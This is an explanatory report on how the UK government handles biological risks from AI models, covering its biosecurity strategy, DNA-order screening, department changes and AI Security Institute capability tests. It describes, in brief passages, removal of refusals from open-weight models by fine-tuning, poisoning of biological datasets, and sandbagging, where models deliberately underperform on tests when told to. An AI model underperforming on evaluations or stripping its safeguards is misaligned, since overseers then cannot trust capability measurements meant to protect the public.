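# How the UK government handles biological risks from AI and access to biological models

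## What are the risks, and which parts of the UK government deal with them?

Biosecurity is the protection of people, animals and plants from harmful biological agents, whether they occur naturally, escape from a laboratory or are released deliberately. Researchers use AI models to design vaccines and detect outbreaks early, but the same models might help someone make a pathogen or toxin. The UK has responded with a national biosecurity strategy, a government body that tests AI models by agreement with the companies that build them, and voluntary guidance for firms that make DNA to order. No UK statute specifically limits the release of biological AI models.

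### Two kinds of model

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two concerns that people often treat as one in public debate, and links each to a type of model.

General-purpose models are large AI models, such as chatbots, that can do many kinds of task, including biology. They learn mostly from text that people have already written, so the immediate fear is that they will explain to almost anyone what only experts now understand. Sandbrink's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and had written protocols for turning a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax into a dangerous one, but he still failed. He may have lacked tacit knowledge, the part of laboratory skill that papers leave out. A chatbot can do little to teach manual skills, but Sandbrink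 thought a model might be able to explain the small adjustments to a method that nobody wrote down but that a colleague could describe.

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. In one early exercise that Sandbrink cites, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and learned the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and some idea of how to obtain them. The exercise could not measure uplift because it had no comparison group using only the internet.

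Specialised biological models raise a different worry, which is that they could expand what an expert is able to design. Developers train these models mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. (Many sources call them "biological design tools" or "AI-enabled biological tools".) AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a familiar example. Some biologists think there is a trade-off between how easily a natural pathogen spreads and how often it kills. Sandbrink worried that a good enough design tool might let a skilled user overcome this trade-off and make a pathogen worse than would arise naturally. He also thought that such tools could make biological weapons more tempting to states. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly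 troops, and a more predictable weapon would weaken that reason for restraint.

Sandbrink himself called these risks largely speculative. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, judged that most biological tools present limited risk and that the size of the risk from the rest is hard to know. He also pointed out that thousands of people can already build viruses from scratch without AI, so the models add to an existing danger. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes the most concrete evidence of what design tools can do. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to compose whole genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed the bacterium *E. coli*. These viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people. The result shows that a model can help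 write a complete working genome, but it doesn't show whether anyone could do the same for a human virus, which is the case that matters for security.

The two kinds of model have also started to become less distinct. Specialised tools require programming skill as well as knowledge of biology, and Halstead, writing when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current, thought general-purpose models were too immature to operate them for a novice. By July 2026, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, cited tests in which AI agents (models that can use software and carry out a chain of tasks on their own) managed the early steps of choosing and running several biological tools. If agents get much better at this, the wider access from general-purpose models and the higher limit from specialised ones would no longer be separate problems.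 These early steps are a long way from a finished pathogen, but the warning carries some weight because the Forum's members build the agents.

### Forms of release

The risk a model poses in practice depends on how its developer releases it. Developers offer most of the leading general-purpose models to the public as closed services. The model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training and needs to run, stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can refuse or log requests, close accounts, or withdraw the model.

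Managed access is narrower, because the developer checks users before letting them in or keeps a model's sensitive functions inside a service it controls. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has suggested that biological tools could reject inputs about pathogens of high pandemic risk, or limit some capabilities to certain users, but it said researchers still needed to test whether such safeguards work. OpenAI has promised a form of managed access, which it calls trusted access, to the AI Biosecurity Lab, a research body the UK government announced in October 2026. The promise covers the company's most capable relevant models.

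With open weights, the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. In practice nobody can undo this, because every download is a complete working copy. The developer can take down the original file but cannot switch off the copies, and a corrected version reaches only people who choose to install it. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further to remove safeguards such as built-in refusals, then circulate the altered version. Halstead describes this as generally easy and cheap. Some developers leave sensitive data out of training, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that further training may restore part of what they left out.

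There is still a case for openness. Sandbrink acknowledges that open release hinders further research the least and can sometimes help outsiders understand a model's risks, while exclusive access may deepen inequalities between those who have it and those who do not. Halstead found that the vast majority of leading biological tools were openly downloadable, which he attributed to the norms of open science in biomedicine.

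A handful of technology companies tend to offer the best general-purpose models only through a service, while many research groups in many countries tend to give specialised models away. A government can start examining the general-purpose models by approaching a few companies, but it has no such short list for specialised models. Specialised models are also harder to test. Testing a chatbot mostly involves checking whether it will repeat dangerous things that experts already know, but pushing a biological design tool to its limit may create dangerous knowledge that nobody had before.

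### From a computer file to a physical agent

An AI model's biological design is a string of letters in a file, which can't infect anyone until it is made into physical material. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes the process as a stack, with biological data at the bottom, then an AI model that turns the data into a design, and then manufacturing that turns the design into physical material. For that last step, many laboratories rely on companies that make synthetic nucleic acid, which is DNA or RNA produced chemically or enzymatically outside living cells. The company usually makes it to order, from a sequence the customer sends, and ships it. The customer still has laboratory work to do after that, but can't start it without the DNA.

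This makes the DNA order a natural point of control. Someone other than the designer can check the design at that stage, and the check works the same way whether the sequence came from a chatbot, a specialised model or a published paper. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains how his company and others like it screen orders. The provider compares each order with known sequences of concern, which are DNA or RNA sequences that contribute to an organism's ability to cause disease or to a toxin's effect. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the order. Sandbrink thought a legal duty to screen would be very effective, and Halstead put it among the first things governments should do. The UK's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary.

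Most screening systems look for sequences similar to those already on file. AI makes this reliance on similarity a greater weakness, because a design tool may be able to change a sequence considerably while preserving its function. Sandbrink cautioned that nobody yet knew how often a redesigned toxin would still work. Screening software will have to improve along with the design tools if screening is to remain an effective control.

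### Who does what in government

No single department is responsible for this subject, but the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government, comes closest. Ministers told Parliament in October 2024 that they had established a lead minister for biosecurity, a senior responsible official and a dedicated Cabinet Office team (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The national strategy divides the work into 15 outcomes, and the UK government's annual progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), lists one or more lead bodies for each.

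That report came out on 14 July 2026, and part of its account of departmental responsibilities was out of date within days. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Since 2023 or soon after, DSIT had been responsible for AI policy, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and engineering biology, which is the design and building of biological parts and organisms for a purpose. According to the UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and engineering biology moved to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The science minister, Chris McDonald, is responsible for engineering biology at BIST, according to the UK government's *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment)*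 page. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet and, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST.

| Body | Part in the biological risks of AI |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | Leads the biosecurity strategy; runs the Biothreats Radar, a shared picture of outbreaks; since July 2026 holds AI strategy and AISI |
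| AISI | Tests advanced AI models, including for help with biological weapons |
| DSIT (until July 2026) | Issued the 2024 screening guidance; led on responsible innovation |
| BIST (since July 2026) | Holds engineering biology and oversees UKRI |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | Funds research; expects those it funds to weigh the risk of misuse |
| Home Office | Leads on biosecurity at the border; works on the security of pathogens and toxins |
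| Health and Safety Executive | Enforces safety rules in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens or genetically modified organisms |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | Does defence research on biological threats at Porton Down, for the Ministry of Defence |
| UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) | Watches for outbreaks and prepares diagnostic tests |

Some of these bodies are more closely connected with AI models than their names suggest. UKHSA uses biological AI tools, including one that estimates the risk of a bird flu strain jumping to people. UKRI funds much academic biology, and its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* makes researchers and their institutions responsible for reducing the potential for misuse, starting with deciding whether a project should go ahead.

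The break-up of DSIT left it unclear which department is responsible for two policy commitments on biological risk. The July progress report gave DSIT the outcome on responsible innovation, which includes the future of DNA screening and the promise to look at options for legislation on AI-enabled biological capabilities. Neither appears in the fact sheet on the reorganisation. Judging by subject, screening would probably follow engineering biology to BIST and the AI work would go to the Cabinet Office, splitting a single policy between two departments. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop argued that dispersal would make coordination across government harder. She was writing about technology policy in general, but her argument applies especially well to biological AI models, which involve both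 AI and engineering biology.

Responsibility was already spread across different bodies before the change. In January 2026, an MP or peer asked whether the government had set a threshold of dangerous capability, including for biological weapons, that would trigger action. Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied that his department's job was to promote responsible AI innovation and uptake, and that a combination of bodies was responsible for managing the weapons risks and defining thresholds (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

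The newest body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, will be an independent non-profit organisation outside the government departments, with £100 million of public money, according to the government's text as reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Its initial work is to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments. This differs from AISI's work and does not include deciding who may release a model.

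### Timeline

- **2018:** The government publishes its first Biological Security Strategy.
- **June 2023:** A new strategy sets the aim of resilience to biological threats by 2030.
- **November 2023:** The UK hosts the first international AI Safety Summit and sets up the AI Safety Institute.
- **October 2024:** DSIT issues voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA.
- **February 2025:** The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
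- **8 July 2025:** The government publishes its first progress report on the 2023 strategy.
- **14 July 2026:** The second progress report includes a commitment to scope options for legislation.
- **20–22 July 2026:** Burnham becomes prime minister and abolishes DSIT; AISI moves to the Cabinet Office.
- **August 2026:** Ministers weigh a law on DNA screening, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.
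- **8 September 2026:** The government declines to back a bill against superintelligent AI but is "exploring" narrower action, as Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports.
- **October 2026:** The government announces the AI Biosecurity Lab and, as Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports, extra money for AISI.

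## What did the 2023 Biological Security Strategy promise, and what has been delivered?

Rishi Sunak's government published the UK's current Biological Security Strategy in June 2023, replacing the one from 2018. By then, COVID-19 had killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, and the National Audit Office had estimated the lifetime cost to public spending at £376 billion. The strategy covers biosecurity as a whole, and AI is a small part of it. The aim is that by 2030 the UK will be resilient to a wide range of biological threats and a world leader in "responsible innovation", meaning research and business that take account of their wider effects, including harmful ones.

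Officials grouped the work under four "pillars" and set 15 outcomes across them. The "understand" pillar covers identifying threats through shared data, regular exercises and the Biothreats Radar. "Prevent" covers biological weapons, the border, the spread of disease and responsible innovation. "Detect" covers surveillance, diagnostic tests and microbial forensics, which means working out where a pathogen came from and whether someone engineered it. "Respond" ranges from emergency plans and new vaccines to cleaning contaminated sites. The government sorted its commitments into short, medium and long term, and promised that a lead minister would report progress to Parliament every year.

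The body of the strategy doesn't say what this would cost each year in total. In a joint response, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience commended the government for allocating £1.5 billion a year to the work and urged it to maintain that level. The first progress report, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), mentions a detailed assessment of all biosecurity spending across government but doesn't give the result. The second, from July 2026, lists many separate sums but no annual total. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these documents whether spending stayed at £1.5 billion a year, or how much of it went on risks from AI.

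### AI in the 2023 text

The strategy presents AI mainly as a source of medicines and economic growth. The UK government expected the country's AI and life sciences companies to build better detection systems, tests and vaccines, and named AI among the skills biosecurity would need. Even under the heading "The Risks", the strategy reports that companies built around AI drug discovery had 18 products in clinical trials by October 2022, up from none in 2020.

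The strategy describes the risk from AI in one sentence, which says that combining bioscience with robotics, machine learning and AI has made automated biology possible and created a new "cyberbiosecurity risk". That term usually refers to the danger that someone will steal or tamper with the data, software and machines that laboratories depend on, which is different from the danger that a model will help someone design or make a pathogen. The preceding paragraph warns that more people can now do high-risk research cheaply and that DNA synthesis could be misused to build new pathogens, but it does not connect either danger with AI.

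The strategy discusses only one biological model in any detail, and approvingly. A two-page case study describes how DeepMind, the London AI company, released AlphaFold openly and helped to publish a free database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures. DeepMind first consulted over 30 experts in biology, biosecurity, ethics and other fields about how to get the most benefit from the release at the least risk. This is the closest the strategy comes to addressing who should have access to a biological model. DeepMind chose to take advice and then to release the model openly, and the government did not go on to ask other developers to do the same. AlphaFold was also a fairly easy case, since it does not design new pathogens.

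The strategy contains nothing on chatbots that might explain laboratory methods, on testing models before release, on open weights or on managed access. The omission is understandable, because ChatGPT had been public for about half a year when the strategy was published, and the government would not set up the AI Safety Institute for another five months. But the government could carry out every commitment in the strategy without doing anything about the release of a biological model, which affects how to read later claims of success.

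### Outcome 5 and the advisory panel

Outcome 5, under the strategy's "prevent" pillar, is the part most relevant to AI. The outcome aims to make the UK a world leader in responsible innovation, and DSIT led on it until July 2026. The UK government described it as a balance between gaining the economic and health benefits of bioscience and guarding against misuse, with "proportionate" safeguards that would not impede innovation.

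The indicators of success are mostly economic. The government would judge itself by whether small companies had a supportive environment for responsible innovation, whether investors found British biotechnology attractive, whether other countries treated the UK as an example of good practice, and whether it kept proposing chapters on innovation in trade agreements. Risk could fall if other countries copied the UK's example, and the indicators do refer to safety standards, but none of them would show whether biology had become harder to misuse in Britain.

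The government promised a permanent dialogue with industry through a new leadership council. It said it would promote and update security guidance for researchers, work with UKRI and other funders to build security into funding decisions, and work with journal editors and preprint sites to limit the publication of dangerous detail. It also said it would agree "security-conscious ways of working" with industry and academia. These "could include" incentives for screening DNA orders and requirements for sellers of benchtop DNA synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. Ministers considered the existing laws on pathogens, genetically modified organisms, exports and company takeovers strong, and said they would keep them under review.

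The leadership council became the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, which DSIT set up in 2023 with members from industry, universities and think tanks. The panel meets every quarter and had met six times by July 2025, according to the UK government. Its chair was then Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. Officials bring policy questions to the panel and use its discussions to decide what to work on. DSIT drew five priorities from those discussions: screening of DNA orders, the convergence of engineering biology with AI and automation, a culture of safe innovation, the security of biological data, and horizon scanning (looking ahead for new risks).

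The panel is advisory, but it has had some effect. DSIT published its screening guidance on the panel's recommendation, and the list of priorities included AI under Outcome 5, although the 2023 commitments there had not mentioned it. Neither progress report describes any power to obtain information from a company or to review a model before release, and neither describes what the panel advised on AI.

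### What the two progress reports record

The table shows how each report covers the promises most closely related to AI. The government later counted testing of AI models as part of the strategy's delivery, although the strategy had not promised it in 2023.

| Promise | Recorded in July 2025 | Recorded in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent dialogue with industry (2023) | Advisory panel meeting quarterly | A second group of outside experts joins |
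| Lower risks from biological data (2023) | Policy still to come | Guidance for major holders of UK genomic data |
| Screening of DNA orders (2023, as a possibility) | Voluntary guidance | Survey of how far people follow the guidance; decision on a legal duty still to come |
| Security in research funding (2023) | Nothing listed | UKRI updates its statement on misuse |
| Shape international norms (2023) | G7 commitment on responsible innovation | Help with an OECD recommendation on synthetic biology; technical exchange with the EU |
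| Policy on engineering biology combined with technologies such as AI (2025) | Policy promised within 12 months | No finished policy listed; options for legislation to follow |
| Testing advanced AI for chemical and biological misuse (no promise in 2023) | Permanent testing capability | AISI report on trends in AI capabilities; a second one promised |

The testing capability is the clearest example in the table of something that now works. The UK government reported that it could now evaluate how advanced AI might assist chemical and biological misuse, and that it had worked with companies on those risks and on setting their own thresholds. Most of the other entries are panels, guidance, surveys and statements. These can be useful, and surveying whether people follow voluntary guidance is a sensible step before deciding on a law. But a commitment to publish guidance is formally met once the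 guidance is published, even if nobody changes what they do.

Some of the entries under "prevent" have even less to do with safeguards. In 2025 the government listed a survey in which most of the 3,000 adults questioned thought engineering biology would generally be good for society. In 2026 it listed under Outcome 5 a £45 million fund to build up the British engineering biology industry. Both fit an outcome that is partly about growth, but neither makes misuse harder.

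One promise also changed between the reports. In July 2025 the government said that over the next year it would develop "proportionate policy solutions" for the risks from biological data, the convergence of engineering biology with emerging technologies, and a culture of safe innovation. When it restated its commitments a year later, before reporting its progress, it mentioned biological data and DNA screening but left out the convergence with emerging technologies, which was the part that covered AI. AI returned in the list for the following year, as a promise to scope options for legislation on AI-enabled biological capabilities. The finished work in both years included no policy on specialised biological models.

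The reports also don't mention the 2023 promise to work with journal editors and preprint sites. The government may still have acted on it, because both reports note that some of its work can't be disclosed for national security reasons. That work could include private conversations with publishers, although guidance for outside companies and researchers is hard to keep secret if they are to follow it.

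Delivery looks much stronger in other parts of the strategy. In 2023 the government promised only to "scope" the Biothreats Radar in the short term. It released a first version to officials in May 2025, and by July 2026 it reported that 14 departments and agencies were using the tool and that it had helped in that year's hantavirus outbreak. The government also held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, and published a pandemic strategy backed by about £1 billion. Moderna opened its vaccine centre in Oxfordshire in September 2025. A hospital programme that identifies respiratory infections from the genetic material in a patient's sample reached 18 NHS sites, which was partial progress towards the 2025 promise to expand from 10 NHS trusts to "up to 30". Doctors in the programme got a diagnosis in an average of seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard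 tests.

This difference is probably due in part to the kind of work involved. The government can build a data tool or run an exercise largely with its own staff and money. To reduce the risk from biological models, it would have to influence outside developers, and the strategy gave it no new means of doing so. The progress on surveillance and vaccines would still help if someone used an AI model to make a pathogen, because early detection and quick treatment would limit the harm, but it would not stop anyone from making one.

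### How the government's account of AI risk changed

By July 2025 the UK government's general description of biological risk had come to include AI. The government wrote that rapid developments in AI-enabled scientific tools and engineering biology offered significant opportunities for drugs and vaccines but could also introduce new risks of misuse. The discussion was still brief, and ministers gave no example of how the misuse might happen.

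A year later, the UK government wrote about the subject at much greater length. It described AI, DNA synthesis and robotic laboratories as advances that reinforced one another. Together, it said, they gave more people the skills and knowledge to do high-risk research at low cost, and gave hostile actors new opportunities to pursue biological weapons. The 2023 strategy had raised almost the same concern about skills and cost, but had attributed it to online information and growing numbers of trained researchers rather than to AI.

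The 2026 report also described ways to attack the technology itself. Someone might "poison" a biological dataset by inserting false or harmful entries so that a model trained on it goes wrong, or manipulate the equipment in an automated laboratory. These are more specific versions of the cyberbiosecurity risk from 2023. For the longer term, the government mentioned mirror biology, the possible creation of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life, which it thought could be dangerous.

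In 2023 ministers called the existing legislation strong, but in a 2026 report they wrote that technology was moving faster than traditional policy could adapt, "creating gaps in oversight, biological security regulation, and preparedness". They were writing about AI and engineering biology in general, and did not specify the gaps or which models fell into them. Still, they were admitting that the instruments of 2023 are not enough, which helps to explain why they raise the possibility of legislation in the same report.

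The government then announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI, including work on the risks from autonomous AI agents and the use of AI to improve biosecurity. The sum covers more than biology, and the report doesn't break it down.

The government gave no evidence in the 2026 text's risk section for how far AI has increased access to dangerous skills, and it did not distinguish chatbots from specialised biological models, although the two need different controls. It cited AISI's published reports for evidence on what advanced AI can do in biology. The 2026 text is therefore more useful as a record of ministers' concerns than as a measure of the danger.

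### Outside assessments

Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, discussed the strategy in *A New National Purpose*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute (Blair and Hague, 2025). They called the strategy world-leading but judged that its implementation in the first year had been "slower than anticipated". They credited Starmer's government with stepping up delivery in the months before May 2025, but wanted it to go much faster. They also thought some departments had concentrated on chronic biological problems and had not prepared enough for acute ones, such as a severe pandemic or an engineered pathogen.

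The government's own dates partly support the judgement that delivery has been slow. DSIT established the advisory panel in 2023 and the AI Safety Institute followed in November, so there was some progress in the first year. But the DNA guidance came out 16 months after the strategy, the microbial forensics consortium held its first in-person event in November 2024, and officials did not see a version of the Biothreats Radar until May 2025. The first full implementation report covered two years, although the strategy had promised to report to Parliament every year.

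Blair and Hague's main proposal was a small taskforce of biotechnology experts from industry, based in the Cabinet Office and led by a national biosecurity adviser. Two months later the UK government listed a Cabinet Office taskforce of officials and external experts among its achievements. This is close to what they proposed, though the government's report doesn't mention an adviser leading it. They also wanted the law to require anyone in the UK buying synthetic DNA for research or business to use a provider that screens its orders. The government had not accepted this by July 2026, when it promised only to decide whether the screening guidance should become law.

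CSER and CLTR responded to the strategy before there was any delivery to judge. They welcomed its plans for clear leadership, better surveillance and international work on responsible innovation. They also asked for four additions: milestones and measurable targets for each of the 15 outcomes, an explanation of how the government would develop regulatory standards for responsible innovation, ways of finding the right outside experts, and a wider range of options in planning for future biological emergencies.

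The government has partly met the first request. In 2025 it reported that it had created a framework of metrics covering each pillar and outcome, to measure progress quantitatively. However, the framework is internal, and neither progress report publishes its results. In July 2026 the government claimed progress on all 15 outcomes and said it was on track to deliver every medium-term commitment by 2028. Readers can check some of that, since Exercise Pegasus took place and the Moderna centre is open. Progress on Outcome 5 is much harder to check, because its medium-term commitment in the 2023 plan was to carry out "a programme of work" on the risks from biological data without stifling innovation, and almost any activity on the subject would satisfy that wording.

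The government has responded less fully to CSER and CLTR on regulatory standards. Three years after the strategy, it had issued voluntary guidance on DNA orders and genomic data but had not decided whether to make either legally binding. It had not issued even voluntary guidance on biological models under Outcome 5, and the work promised for the following year would begin with a study of the options.

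## How does the AI Security Institute test for chemical and biological misuse, and what has it found?

Ministers count AISI's testing among their achievements in biosecurity. AISI has examined more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. It published its first public overview of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025. The report covers large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, from 2022 to October 2025. According to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), it was meant to counter hype and misinformation about what advanced AI can do. In July 2026 the UK government promised a second edition within 12 months and said it would inform policy on the combination of AI and biology. The figures below come from the first edition.

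AISI's testing methods differ mainly in how closely they resemble real laboratory work, ranging from written questions to studies in which novices work at a laboratory bench. AISI can rerun a set of questions on every new model, but a laboratory study takes people, equipment and weeks. Most of the published results therefore come from the methods that provide the least evidence of what a person could do. Almost all of these results concern general-purpose models, because specialised biological models need different tests.

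### Questions with expert baselines

AISI developed two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. They cover general knowledge, designing experiments, laboratory techniques and interpreting results from scientific software. The questions are open-ended, so a model has to write an answer and can't guess from a list of options.

For comparison, AISI put the questions to people with doctorates in relevant subjects or comparable professional experience. They scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. AISI made the questions difficult on purpose, and a doctorate usually covers only a small part of a subject, which helps explain why the experts' scores were low.

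AISI reports models' scores as a percentage above or below the experts' scores, not as a difference in percentage points. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the experts in biology. A model first beat the experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% above them. The experts got 38% of the biology questions right, so the best model got roughly 61% right. Models were weaker in chemistry, but AISI described them as catching up fast.

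A high score shows that a model can correctly answer well-phrased questions. This matters for security because a novice with such a model can get answers that once required years of training or a helpful expert. But the test questions come from people who know what to ask, and a novice may not.

### Planning, troubleshooting and agent tasks

In the next group of tests, models do parts of a scientist's work. For what AISI calls long-form tasks, a model writes a protocol, which is a set of step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. AI graders mark the protocol out of 10, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing, so the procedure would fail. To check the marks, AISI had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. They can now write one in seconds, compared with several hours for an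 expert, and can tailor it to the reader's level of knowledge.

Experiments often go wrong even with good instructions, so AISI also tests troubleshooting. It describes a common problem in an experiment and asks a model for advice. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every advanced model that AISI tested did. The best model scored a little over 80%, almost 90% higher than their score.

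A newer version of this test adds images, because a novice may not know how to describe what has gone wrong. The model might receive a photograph of a petri dish or an instrument reading, along with a question a beginner would ask. Until shortly before the report, models did far worse on this version than a doctoral student from a relevant laboratory would have. In mid-2025, they beat the expert baselines for the first time.

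For its agent tasks, AISI gave models web search and biology software and asked them to design plasmids, which are small circular pieces of DNA widely used in genetic engineering. In the easier version, AISI told the model which database entries to fetch. In the harder one, the model had to work out which sequences it needed. Models could find and retrieve the sequences even from general instructions, but they struggled to complete the whole design and made mistakes such as joining sequences in the wrong order. AISI still thought this kind of help might cut the work from weeks to days.

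| Test | Expert baseline or pass mark | Best models by late 2025 | First reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | About 60% above the experts | Early 2024 |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Behind biology but catching up | Not stated |
| Writing protocols | 5 out of 10 for a feasible plan | Detailed and accurate plans for a range of tasks | Late 2024 |
| Biology troubleshooting (text) | 44% | Almost 90% above the experts | Mid-2024 |
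| Troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Above the experts | Mid-2025 |
| Plasmid design by agents | None given | Find the sequences but struggle to complete a design | Not yet |

These scores could be too high or too low. AI systems mark many of the answers, and AISI says it is still working on how to check their marking. AISI may also be underestimating the models, because it often can't retrain a model for a task, as a determined user with an open-weight model could, and it doesn't always build the best tools around one. A model might also deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this when told to, but had not found any doing it without being told.

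### Studies with novices

Human uplift studies add a comparison group that has only the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the first of these studies, which were done on paper. RAND, an American research organisation, had 45 people plan a biological attack in teams, and the teams with a model didn't score significantly higher than those without. OpenAI ran a similar exercise using GPT-4, with 50 biologists and 50 students, and also found no statistically significant effect. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't publish the full details. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk, and criticised the studies as small and often opaque about their methods. Some of them, including the lead author, worked for AI developers, but their criticism of the methods was fair.

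AISI later found a much larger effect in a written task. It asked non-experts to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Those using advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those using only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

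Odds are different from chances, however. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54% of the AI group succeeded, a rate 2.7 times as high. AISI doesn't give either group's success rate in the report, so readers can't work out the difference between them.

AISI has also run its own laboratory studies. It reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (hands-on work with chemicals or biological material) with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This evidence is much weaker than it sounds, because AISI gives no success rate for a group without AI, and some novices succeed at laboratory work without it. The link with heavier use may also arise because people who are more motivated, or who get further with the experiment, ask more questions.

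### The randomised trial

The best public evidence on laboratory work comes from the United States. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran an eight-week randomised trial in summer 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

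The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them any biology or showed them how to use the equipment. The researchers set five tasks that together modelled a way of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants first learned to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus, and the final task was to measure genetic material. The virus was a modified form of one commonly used in gene therapy. Participants had to find their own instructions and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

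People in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so they couldn't have caused a poor result. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and two more completions in the AI group would have reversed it.

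The results for individual tasks were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

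The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the models, was one of two funders and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct. The researchers also registered the main measure in advance and kept the assessors blind, which would have made it hard to bias the result.

### Why high scores and a null trial can both be true

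By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an American non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Yet people in the AI group, who could use o3 and newer models for eight weeks, were no more likely than the others to complete the core tasks. Several things can explain this, and they probably all contributed.

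One limitation is that the trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The work turned out to be far harder for novices than they or their advisers had thought. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is consistent with the AI group's completion rate being anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. That range includes the effect the researchers had expected, which was slightly more than a doubling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* cautiously concludes that the trial gives some confidence there was no large effect, though the trial doesn't rule one out.

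Participants also had to complete every task in a series to succeed on the main measure. AI seems to have helped with growing cells, but this could raise the overall completion rate only slightly because so few people completed DNA assembly and virus production.

Another explanation is that novices use models differently from testers. AISI's questions are well-phrased and contain the relevant facts, while a beginner may leave out an important detail and fail to notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models had become good at interpreting them by then. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, which conflicts with AISI's finding that novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

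Tacit knowledge probably mattered too. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because a video can show what careful handling or a healthy dish of cells looks like. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

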